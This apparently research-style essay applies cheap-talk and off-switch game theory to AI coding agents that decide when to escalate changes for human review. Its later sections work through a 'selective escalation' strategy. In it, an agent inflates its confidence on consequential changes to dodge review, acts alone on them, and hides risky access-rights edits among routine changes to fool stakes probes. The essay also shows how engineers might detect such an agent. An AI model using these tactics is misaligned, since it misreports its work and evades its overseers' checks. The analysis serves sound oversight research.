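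Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, since both sides prefer it before the agent sees its case. As Blume and colleagues explain, the usual methods for ruling out equilibria don't help to choose among them here. These methods restrict what the principal may believe after an unexpected message, but when messages don't directly affect payoffs, an equilibrium can use every message, so that none is unexpected.

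The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a test for equilibria. An equilibrium fails if some group of agents could announce itself with a new message, and exactly the members of that group would gain if the principal believed it. In the two-word equilibrium at b = 0.12, the agent could add "very high" for chances above 0.59. If the principal believed it, she would respond with 0.80, and exactly the agents above 0.59 would prefer that to 0.63, her response to "high", so the equilibrium fails. But "very high" wouldn't keep its meaning. Plain "high" would now mean 0.26 to 0.59, she would respond to it with 0.43, and an agent at 0.55 would start saying "very high" too. In games of this kind, every equilibrium fails Farrell's test whenever an informative one exists, so the test can't help choose between them.

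Chen, Kartik and Sobel's test is more useful. It rejects an equilibrium if an agent with the worst possible case would rather reveal it than accept the equilibrium outcome. At b = 0.12, an agent whose fix is certain to fail wants a freedom of 0.12. In the uninformative equilibrium it gets 0.5, so it would rather reveal the truth and get 0. In the equilibrium with two words it gets 0.13, which is so close to what it wants that it has no reason to reveal more. Under fairly general conditions, this test picks the most informative equilibrium. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2004) gets a similar result by adding a small penalty for misreporting. The most informative equilibrium survives, and the uninformative one doesn't unless it is the only one.

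### What people do

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to one student, the agent, who sent a message about it to a second student, the principal. The principal then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The principal earned most by matching the true number, and the agent earned most if the choice was d above it, where d was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Both knew d and the payoffs, and no two students were paired more than once.

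The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those that Cai and Wang observed.

| d | What the agent can credibly reveal | True number and message: predicted, observed | Message and choice: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact number | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 1 or 3, against 5, 7 or 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 |
| 2 | 1, against anything higher | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 |
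| 4 | nothing | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 |

The students revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5 they revealed more than the theory allows, and the principals relied on the messages more than it allows.

This openness did not help the principals. At d = 4, agents sent the message "9" in 332 of 580 cases. In those cases the true number averaged 6.0, and principals chose 6.6 on average. When agents sent "5", the true number averaged 3.3 and principals chose 4.3. Principals earned 65.8 points a round, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Agents earned 36.9, compared with a predicted 29.5.

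The messages contained information that a careful principal could have used. In a session of 31 rounds at d = 4, the best possible response to the agents' actual messages would have earned the principal 76.6 points a round, compared with 58.2 for believing every message. The agents would have earned 48.7 by always saying "9", but only 22.8 by always telling the truth.

Cai and Wang found no sign that the students moved towards the equilibrium during that session. The correlation between the true number and the message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. But they note that in an earlier experiment, which ran for 60 rounds and showed players how others had behaved, agents came to reveal less and principals became less gullible. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), each principal had two agents with private biases, and the agents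 exaggerated more over time until communication broke down. Some of the excess honesty may therefore be due to inexperience.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty in Taiwan. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, review 25 years of such experiments and conclude that the effect of bias is well supported, but that there is little or no evidence that people communicate in intervals. Instead, people mostly exaggerate. So I trust the theory's prediction of the direction of this effect more than its prediction of the number of intervals.

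### Lying costs

One explanation for the excess honesty is that lying has drawbacks for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) names three: penalties if the lie is detected, the work of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying. Kartik adds a term to the agent's loss that grows with the size of the lie, multiplied by a number k that sets how heavily lying counts overall.

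In the resulting equilibrium, almost every agent overstates. The principal expects this and discounts the reports, so an agent that told the truth would seem to have a weaker case than it does. Agents with poor cases still reveal exactly how strong their cases are, because each sends a different inflated number. Agents with good cases bunch together at the top of the scale, because nobody can claim more than 100%.

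Suppose b = 0.12 and the agent's penalty for a lie is the same as for a decision that is wrong by the same amount (k = 1, with squared penalties). The overstatement rises from zero for the worst fixes to nearly 0.12, and every agent whose true confidence is above about 0.83 claims certainty. The principal can subtract the inflation from all reports below certainty, and her expected loss falls from 0.035 to about 0.0004. As k approaches zero, more and more agents claim certainty and this improvement disappears.

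Lying costs probably aren't the main reason for the students' behaviour, though. In Cai and Wang's long session, only two of 32 students consistently told the truth as agents. Eight usually claimed the number they wanted the principal to choose, and ten usually said "9", as if they expected her to discount the claim. This pattern suggests that people start from the truth and reason one or two steps ahead, but not all the way to the equilibrium.

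Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the two explanations against each other. They put players in teams of two and had teammates exchange advice, which showed what each expected the other side to do. Most truthful messages about private information were the sender's best response to those expectations. Honesty in a separate task, where no other player acted on the report, poorly predicted honesty in the game. Some evidence points the other way. Blume and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which players' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort.

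A language model can write "93%" as easily as "60%", so falsifying a bare number takes no extra effort. Faking a log of passing tests would take more work. Penalties deter lying only if the principal checks the reports and acts on what she finds. Training could also produce something like a dislike of lying, but it would have to be strong enough to compete with the agent's other goals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models playing the agent in this game revealed far more than the theory allows, although vaguer reports wouldn't have benefited the agent in that set-up. If people are open mainly because they think only a step or two ahead, a more capable agent that thinks further ahead may be less open.

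### Unknown biases and narrow ranges

The principal in the model knows the agent's bias, b, but nobody can look up this number for a real coding agent, and a wrong guess can increase her loss. Suppose she thinks b is 0.12 and responds to "low" and "high" with 0.13 and 0.63. If the bias is really 0.2, the agent says "high" whenever t is above 0.18, and she loses 0.048 instead of the 0.035 she expects. If the bias is 0.38 or more, the agent always says "high", and she loses 0.100, more than if she had never listened.

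She also knows how good the agent's fixes are in general. The same bias limits communication more when the range of possible cases is narrow. If every fix has a chance between 0.6 and 1, two intervals are possible only when b is below 0.1, so an agent with a bias of 0.12 can say nothing credible. She loses little by this (0.013) because she already knows that the fixes are fairly good. But after an update to the agent, she may not know which range applies.

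In the model, the agent's bias is the same in every case, but a real agent might want extra freedom only for certain actions and have no reason to be misleading about the rest.

The agent also speaks only once, but Blume and colleagues describe theoretical work in which two rounds of conversation convey more information when b is below 1/8. An unreliable channel, which sometimes replaces the message with a random one, can help when b is below 1/4. The principal can't be sure that a "low" report is genuine, so she responds to it less severely, and the agent loses less by admitting doubt.

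When there is only one decision, the agent also has no future approvals to protect. Cai and Wang reproduced this condition by never pairing the same two students twice. A coding agent, however, usually reports to the same team every day.

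## Does an agent designed to defer still defer when its goals differ?

In the cheap-talk models, the principal decides how closely to check. When the agent chooses whether to act or ask, the principal can review only what the agent brings to her. AI safety researchers have built several models in which the agent does better by asking, but each result depends on an assumption about the agent's goals.

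### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to let it proceed. The action is worth u to both the human and the robot, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The private information here therefore belongs to the human, who is the principal, because it is about what she wants.

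If the robot goes ahead, it expects E[u]. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when u is positive and vetoes it when u is negative, so the robot expects E[max(u, 0)]. That is never less than E[u] or 0, so waiting is never a mistake. The gain from waiting rather than going ahead is

E[max(u, 0)] − E[u] = P(u < 0) × E[−u | u < 0],

which is the expected harm that her veto prevents.

Suppose a change by the coding agent is worth +2 to the engineer with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Merging it has an expected value of 0.5. Asking her first has an expected value of 1.4, because she would reject the change if it were bad, and the difference of 0.9 is the expected harm avoided. The agent would still prefer to ask even if it were 99% sure she would like the change.

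Even when the payoffs are the same, this incentive shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes surer of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell's group points out that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The cost of a review and the reviewer's reliability also matter, as they do for the approval threshold. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) represent a fallible human as one who sometimes acts on the exact opposite of u. If the engineer decides correctly with probability r, asking is worth 1.4r − 0.9(1 − r), which is more than 0.5 only if r is above 0.61.

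### An agent that wants something else

The result depends on the robot and the human having the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare their game with economists' models of employers and employees. In their game, the robot and the human have no "inherent" misalignment, and any misalignment comes from the difficulty of writing down what the human wants.

Now let the action be worth v to the agent, while the engineer still vetoes it whenever u is negative. Merging gives the agent E[v]. Asking gives it the same, minus whatever v it would have received in the cases she vetoes. So it is willing to ask rather than merge only if

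E[v | u < 0] ≤ 0.

In other words, the changes she would veto must, on average, have zero or negative value to the agent. Asking must also be at least as good for the agent as switching itself off, which requires E[v | u ≥ 0] ≥ 0. Both conditions hold whenever v = u, which gives the original theorem.

A hypothetical agent gains 1 whenever it closes a ticket with a working change and loses 4 if it causes an outage. It can't tell in advance which of three cases it is in.

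| Result of merging | Probability | Worth to the engineer (u) | Worth to the agent (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and she is happy with it | 0.70 | +2 | +1 |
| Breaks the login page | 0.10 | −5 | −4 |
| Works, but drops a feature she wants | 0.20 | −2 | +1 |

The engineer would veto the last two cases. Together they contribute 0.1 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2 to the agent's expected payoff, so it asks. Although its goals differ from hers, it gains more from her vetoing outages than it loses from her vetoing dropped features. If the chance of an outage falls to 0.04 and the chance of a dropped feature rises to 0.26, the sum becomes +0.10 and the agent merges without asking. The engineer then expects 0.68 instead of the 1.4 she would get if it asked. An agent that could tell the two cases apart would have no reason to ask her about dropped features, which leads to selective escalation.

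A similar calculation applies to an agent that shares the engineer's payoff but also gains b from approval. When review is free, the agent still defers as long as b is no larger than the average harm in the vetoed cases, which is 3 in this example.

The agent in the table is just as unsure of the engineer's preferences as the original robot, but its uncertainty doesn't make it ask. If an agent gains 1 from every merge, whatever the result, asking reduces its expected gain by the probability of a veto, which is 0.3 here. If its designers make it less sure of what she wants, so that it thinks a veto is as likely as not, the reduction grows to 0.5 and it has a stronger reason not to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that an AI system trying to maximise a human's utility leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about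 that utility. Uncertainty is not sufficient for an agent that is trying to maximise something else.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could stop a robot from deferring to a human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot doesn't know which value the human places on the risky action. There is also a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error, so that it values the risky action at 54 when the human values it at −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action in either case. The human's instructions reveal which value is correct, but the robot takes the risky action anyway, even when she tells it to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50 to her, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. Since she can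 never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

Carey restores a positive expected payoff of 0.9 by hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the instruction is available, it does. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also stops relying on uncertainty to make the agent defer. It proposes separate safety rewards ranked strictly above the task reward, so no amount of task success can compensate for tampering with the off switch. Both proposals could work for an agent with a bad task goal, but only if the agent actually has the rule or ranking its designers intended.

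Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. Carey's faulty robot is an extreme case of the second problem, because no evidence about the human would correct its sign error.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models deference over many steps without relying on uncertainty about preferences. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses to play (carry out the proposal) or to ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or to oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the proposal goes ahead. She can't stop an agent that plays, so her control depends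 on the agent choosing to ask.

The main guarantee needs two conditions. First, the game must be a potential game. This means there is a single function Φ of both sides' strategies, and whenever one side changes its own strategy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The human's payoff can then be written as Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy. Second, the ask-burden condition requires that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, which excludes cases where the human benefits merely from being asked.

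Under these conditions, Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by playing where it would otherwise ask, the human doesn't lose. The agent's gain equals the rise in Φ, and the human's payoff changes by that rise plus a nonnegative change in her remainder. So wherever asking would be better for the human, the agent also prefers to ask.

When goals diverge, the potential condition fails. The simplest case is a single round in which oversight always means shutdown. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the system is off and both get 0. If the human then switches to trusting, the action goes ahead and her payoff changes by u. The agent's switch to playing after that doesn't change its own payoff. If the agent switches to playing first instead, its payoff changes by v, and the human's later switch to trusting doesn't change hers. Both routes end with the agent playing and the human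 trusting, but the potential Φ changes by u along the first and by v along the second. Φ can have only one value at that endpoint, so u must equal v. In this case, assuming that a potential exists is equivalent to assuming shared goals.

Overman and Bayati also give approximate guarantees for goals that differ a little. Suppose each side's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step. A move to autonomy that benefits the agent can then lower the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. This bound is loose for long tasks. In one of their experiments, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the bound is 200, while the penalty for a single safety violation is 50.

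That experiment takes place in a gridworld, a simple simulated map on which the agent moves from square to square. The agent had learned an efficient route to a goal before the researchers put lava across it in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so her correction was a random safe move. With fully shared rewards, violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both sides intervened at about half of the steps at first and at 28.2% by the end. In a variant, the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the agent's penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps, the human oversaw about 32%, and there were still no violations. The two sides' rewards differed only in the penalties for checking, because both still lost 50 whenever the agent entered the lava.

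The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates software tools. In one, a user wants party guests to be able to open a smart lock from 8 pm but doesn't say when their access should end. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3, and a violation here carries a penalty of 40. The expected reward is −32 if the assistant never asks, about −18 if it asks at every step, and about +21 if it asks only at the two risky steps.

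Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as its human overseer. On 30 scenarios kept out of training, the average reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. The trained agent asked at over 99% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer intervened at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. At the start of training, when its prompt told it to ask about ambiguous or risky actions, the agent already asked at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so much of what it learned was to stop asking unnecessary questions.

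These results show that two language models can learn to coordinate when they receive the same reward, but the experiments didn't test an agent that gains from something the overseer would stop. In the smart-lock scenario, an agent that was penalised 3 for each question but nothing for a violation would have no reason to ask, even if it fully recognised the risk.

Overman and Bayati answer that their conditions are specifications for the oversight system's designer to meet, and they don't assume the conditions hold naturally. The designer writes one reward that penalises violations, questions and oversight, and gives it to both sides. This doesn't require access to the original system's goals, because that system only proposes actions and a separately trained policy decides when to ask. The plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* from its ICML 2026 presentation likewise describes rewards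 designed to make cooperation "the natural outcome".

This is a reasonable answer if the policy that decides when to ask pursues the designer's reward. The layer around the proposing system would then catch dangerous proposals even if that system were badly misaligned. But a principal who worries that her agent's goals differ from hers usually worries about the part that decides when to ask. Writing a shared reward doesn't establish that training produced a policy that pursues it. Overman and Bayati describe their work as a complement to research on adversarial agents that gives conditions under which a cooperative agent will defer.

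### When shared goals are not enough

Even an agent that wants exactly what the principal wants may have good reasons not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

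| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the principal refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Each then gets 1 on average. If the agent instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 7/4. The old code can do little harm, and asking about it would make her refuse in the case where it works. So an agent's acting without asking is weak evidence that its goals differ from the principal's.

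The problem would disappear if either side could tell the other everything it knew, since the better-informed side could then decide. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the agent defer less under the best policy.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines what happens when the principal doesn't treat a question as a warning. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. If the bracket is damaged, the grab has an expected payoff of −840, mainly because the stack will probably topple into the aisle. If the shelf is sound, the expected payoff is +430. The robot and the operator share these payoffs, and each question reduces the shared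 payoff by 100.

The operator thinks that there is a 0.30 chance of a hazard. Her expected payoff from letting the robot proceed is

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49,

so she lets it proceed. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1270, or about 0.34. If the robot's question doesn't change her estimate, she will say yes, and the question will have wasted 100. The robot knows this and doesn't ask. It carries out the grab, although it knows about the bracket and would like her to stop it.

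If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the grab as soon as it asked, and her initial estimate of 0.30 would no longer matter. The robot would still need reason to think she minds toppled stacks, because Tong allows for another type of operator who would want the grab to go ahead. Asking would be worthwhile if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 0.12. In the example that chance is 0.5, so asking would improve the expected payoff in a hazardous case by 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320.

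If the hazard persists, repeated rounds can get the operator out of this trap in two ways. One is that she sees the results. With a damaged bracket, each grab has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and neither ever happens with a sound shelf. She therefore learns of the hazard after 1.1 grabs on average, usually through one accident. When outcomes are less clear-cut, she needs to see more of them, especially if she was initially confident that the shelf was safe.

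The robot's other option is to ask in every round when there is a hazard and never when there isn't. In Tong's version, the operator doesn't react to the first question in time, and the dangerous grab goes ahead. But because she knows the robot's rule, she is certain of the hazard from the next round on and stops the grab if she is the type who minds. This is better than always acting alone if the chance that she minds exceeds 0.12 divided by the weight given to the next round. With a weight of 0.95, the threshold rises only from about 0.119 to 0.125.

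The robot keeps to this rule because it shares the operator's goal of avoiding both accidents and needless questions. A robot that gained from every completed grab and lost nothing when a stack fell would not ask. The operator could still believe any question it asked, but she could learn nothing about the bracket from its silence. She would still learn from the accidents. Whether the robot then started asking would depend on how much it valued her future trust. Tong's model doesn't include this motive because its robot has no interests of its own.

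## Why would an agent escalate harmless cases and act alone on consequential ones?

An agent that can predict which of its changes the engineer would veto can apply the condition for deferring to each kind of change separately. If the condition holds for only some kinds, the agent escalates those and acts alone on the rest.

Suppose training rewarded a coding agent for closing tickets quickly. If the agent tells an engineer that it is unsure about the wording of an error message, she corrects it in minutes and the ticket closes. If it tells her that it is unsure about a database migration, she spends days reviewing the change and often rejects it. Both therefore want her to review error messages the agent is unsure about, but the agent does not want her to review migrations it is unsure about.

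### Where the conflict lies

In the cheap-talk model where the principal chooses how much freedom to give each fix, the agent always wanted more freedom than she did, by the same amount. Suppose instead that it wants 1/8 more than she does for some fixes and exactly what she wants for the rest. The table shows the most it can credibly tell her.

| Fixes for which the agent wants extra freedom | What it can credibly report | Principal's expected loss |
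|---|---|---|
| All | whether the chance of working is above 0.25 | 0.036 |
| Only those with a chance below 0.5 | whether the chance is above 0.25 | 0.036 |
| Only those with a chance above 0.5 | the exact chance up to 0.5; otherwise only that it is higher | 0.010 |

The last row is the intuitive case. When the chance of success is below one half, the agent and the principal agree on how much freedom the agent should have. An agent whose fix has a 40% chance of working wants a freedom of 0.40, so it has no reason to report anything else. Above one half they disagree, so the agent can say only "more than half", and the principal responds with 0.75. The agent can't credibly split the upper half into two intervals, because the second would have to be longer than the first by four times the bias. That is 0.5, the length of the whole upper half, which leaves no room for the first interval.

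In the middle row, the conflict covers just as many fixes, but the principal is no better off than if it covered all of them. The agent doesn't want to mislead her about a 90% fix, but it can't credibly distinguish that fix from a 30% one. If she believed exact reports above one half, an agent with a 45% fix would report 57.5%. She would then have to discount all reports of 57.5%, including the honest ones, and the same problem would spread to higher reports.

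*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) studies a version of this problem in which the bias changes linearly from case to case. If the two sides disagree enough, communication helps the principal but leaves the agent worse off than if it had not been asked, whether or not the principal can commit to a decision rule.

*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) restates a 2010 theorem about biases that change direction. An agent has an outward bias if it wants more freedom for its best fixes than the principal would give them, and less for its worst. There is no upper limit on the number of intervals such an agent can credibly report, whereas the number is finite if the bias always points the same way.

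*Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) derives a general rule for how interval length varies when biases are small. When all cases are equally likely, the square of the interval length changes at eight times the bias as one moves up the scale. A report's vagueness therefore depends on the bias accumulated between that case and the point where reports are most precise, not only on the bias in the case itself. If the agent wants more freedom for poor fixes and less for good ones, its reports are vaguest in the middle, where the two sides agree most.

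Reducing the conflict in only some cases can make communication worse. In Dilmé's example, a central banker's announcements lean towards a long-term goal, whether the true value is above or below it. A successor with a smaller bias about high values but the same bias about low ones announces high values less precisely than the first banker did. In principle, a developer who trained away only part of an agent's divergent goals could get a similar result.

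An agent and its principal can agree on most cases and still fail to communicate. Suppose that changes are either routine or consequential, and the principal wants to review only the consequential ones. Without review, the agent gains 1 from merging a routine change and 5 from merging a consequential one. Both sides want routine changes to go through, but the agent would describe every change as routine, so the description tells the principal nothing. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study an agent that publicly chooses how to investigate, privately sees the result and then reports it. They prove that with two possible states, no information gets through if, whenever a change of state makes an action more attractive to one side, it makes that action less attractive to the other. This holds even if both sides rank all the actions identically in one of the states.

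Some of the ticket-closing agent's routine changes are doubtful and others are sound. Like the engineer, the agent wants only the doubtful ones reviewed, so its requests for review are credible. When it doesn't ask for a review, the change could be either a sound routine one or a consequential one that it wants to get past her.

### One thousand decisions

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 980 are routine and 20 are consequential. An honest agent escalates 98 of the routine cases and the 12 consequential changes that each have a 50% chance of working. The other eight consequential changes are almost certain to work. A selective agent escalates the same 98 routine cases, but reports 95% confidence in the 12 doubtful consequential changes and merges them itself.

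| | Honest agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases escalated | 98 | 98 |
| Consequential cases escalated | 12 | 0 |
| Share of all cases escalated | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Average gap between the report and the agent's own probability | 0 | 0.0054 |
| Expected failures among consequential changes | about 0 | 6 |

A report of 95% is enough to avoid review because the engineer thinks these changes are routine and applies her usual threshold of 75%. If she knew that a failure would be 1,000 times as bad as a review, her threshold would be 99.9%, and a report of 95% would prompt her to review the change.

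The two summary statistics barely change. The agent overstates its confidence by 45 points in 12 cases, which averages out to 0.0054 over 1,000 cases. That is smaller than the gap of about 0.01 that remained in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates even after refitting.

The harm depends almost entirely on W, the loss from one consequential failure, measured in reviews. The selective agent saves the engineer 12 reviews but causes six expected consequential failures, so her extra loss is 6W − 12. If a consequential failure is no worse than a routine one (W = 4), she loses 12. She loses 588 if W = 100 and 5,988 if W = 1,000, which is about 54 times the 110 reviews she does when the agent is honest. The escalation rate and the average gap are the same for all three values of W.

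### What silence tells the principal

Suppose now that the engineer knows exactly what the agent is doing, but can't tell which changes are consequential. The agent has left 902 cases unescalated. The 12 bad bets make up 1.3% of them, and six will probably fail. To stop those six failures she would have to review all 902, which is worthwhile only if

6W > 902, or W > 150.

So unless a consequential failure is worse for her than about 150 reviews, she does better to accept the agent's silence, although she knows that it is hiding something. With W = 140, she expects to lose 840 per thousand decisions to the agent, even though she fully understands its strategy.

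The limit also depends on the routine cases. If 5% of the unescalated routine changes fail at a cost of 4 each, reviewing everything also prevents a loss of about 176, and the limit falls to about 120. Uncertainty about the agent raises the limit. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent is selective and a nine-in-ten chance that it is honest, the limit rises from 150 to about 1,500.

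Above the limit, the strategy fails because the engineer reviews everything and the agent merges nothing alone. An agent that could commit to restraint would do better. With W = 300, it could merge five of the 12 alone and escalate the other seven. The expected harm from those five would be 750, less than the 895 reviews she would need to find them. With six, the expected harm would be 900, and she would start reviewing.

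In these calculations, she reviews either all of the unescalated cases or none of them. She could instead review a random sample, which would make hiding any case risky for the agent without requiring 902 reviews.

### Can the agent tell which cases matter?

To escalate selectively, the agent must recognise the cases where her review would thwart it. If it can't, it has to escalate either all 110 doubtful changes or none. Suppose the agent gains g from each review of a routine change and loses L from each review of a consequential one. It then escalates all 110 as long as 98g is more than 12L, which means L is less than about eight times g. An agent that is worse at judging stakes may therefore be safer to work with, provided it still knows when it is unsure.

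At least some language models carry information about stakes internally. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it read synthetic conversations. They then tested the probes on different data, including medical notes and requests to use software tools. A randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scored above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the probes may partly reproduce how it classifies stakes, although human checks largely matched its labels.

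A model can have the information and still not act on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should do the task in one version and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change. The models were no more careful when a mistake would have had effects outside the conversation. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only involved reading and reporting.

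On the pairs built around high-stakes actions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly 53% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In some of the altered tasks, the problem appeared only partway through. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the model had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and continued anyway. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content.

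These models, which are older than the current frontier, had no evident reason to want the risky actions to go through, so their failures look more like poor judgement than strategy. But either way, a principal reading the log would see a consequential action that the agent took without asking. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party add-ons, helps separate poor judgement from strategy. It counts agents that show no sign of noticing a risk separately from agents that report the risk and proceed. The second group may still just be bad at stopping, and an agent that wanted to hide its reasons wouldn't report the risk.

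### Can the principal tell?

If the engineer could pick out the 20 consequential changes herself, she could review them all, whatever the agent said about them. This would take 20 reviews and prevent six failures, so it would be worthwhile whenever W is above 3.3. The threshold is 150 instead because she can't sort the cases.

She doesn't need to sort them well. When set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model they tried as a classifier caught 55%. If a tool had the probe's error rates on code changes, it would flag about nine consequential changes and nine routine ones among the 902 unescalated cases. Reviewing these would prevent 2.6 of the six expected failures, which is worthwhile if W is above about 7.

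That still leaves more than three failures. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a first filter, with a looser setting so that it catches more cases, and passing those cases to a more demanding check. Wrongly flagging 20% of the routine changes would add about 176 cases to that check, which may be acceptable if a machine does it but probably not if the engineer does.

A strategic agent could also make its consequential changes look routine. In the researchers' trials, a harmful request scored lower when it came after a request for a travel itinerary, and the probe missed a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". An agent could similarly put a change to access rights in the middle of a long cleanup of file names. Simple rules based on what a change affects would be harder to evade. The engineer could require a review of anything that alters permissions or the customer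 database, whatever the agent says about it. Such rules work only for dangers she has anticipated.

### Do the failures come to light?

If the engineer could see together the 12 changes that the agent rated at 95%, the six failures among them would be strong evidence against the agent. With honest ratings, the chance of six or more failures is about one in 90,000. Each failure would multiply the odds that the agent is selective by ten, because changes honestly rated at 95% fail one time in 20 and falsely rated ones fail half the time. If she initially thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the agent was selective, one failure would raise it to 53% and a second in a row to 92%.

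They are much harder to see in the pooled record. Suppose the agent also rates its 882 unescalated routine changes at 95%, and this is accurate. She expects about 45 failures among the 894 changes with that rating, and the selective agent produces about 50. Chance alone moves the number by six or seven either way. The excess would reach two standard deviations only after nearly 6,000 decisions, and by then about 35 consequential changes would have failed.

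Selective escalation is therefore safer for the agent when the damage is slow to appear or has several possible causes. If a bad migration takes down the website within the hour, she will notice and ask why the agent was so sure. But a change that gives the agent wider access to customer data may never cause a failure that gets logged, and if the data leaks a year later, many other changes could be to blame.

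She also has to suspect the agent. Arghal and colleagues show that if the user assumes reports are honest, she treats a failure after a confident report as an honest mistake, so it doesn't reduce her belief in the agent's honesty. In their game, the user observes the agent's performance only on tasks that she delegates. The engineer is partly in the reverse position, because she closely inspects only the work that the agent escalates. The selective agent lets her examine its judgement on 98 routine changes but on none of the changes where their goals differ.

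### What a good record of asking is worth

The honest agent and the selective one ask the same 98 sensible questions, so an engineer can't use those questions to tell them apart, although seeing an agent ask them will naturally lead her to start trusting it. The total number of escalations doesn't help much either, because the honest agent escalates only 12 more cases per thousand, and the total would vary by about ten between batches anyway.

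The questions are evidence that the agent doesn't bluff about everything. Suppose she initially thinks her agent is equally likely to be honest, selective or a bluffer that never escalates. After the 98 questions she can rule out the bluffer, and the chance that the agent is honest rises from one third to one half. More questions about routine changes won't raise it further.

If she can identify five past changes that clearly mattered, she will learn far more from checking whether the agent asked about them than from its whole routine record. The honest agent escalates 60% of consequential cases, so the chance that it would ask about none of the five is about 1%.

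An agent may have a general habit of asking when unsure, which could make selective escalation harder than we have assumed so far. Most cases in training are probably routine, and "ask when in doubt" is a simpler policy than "ask when in doubt unless a review would interfere with your goals". If training produced the simpler policy, the agent might follow it in consequential cases too, even if it would gain by acting alone. Its good behaviour in routine cases would then be evidence about how it behaves in consequential ones.

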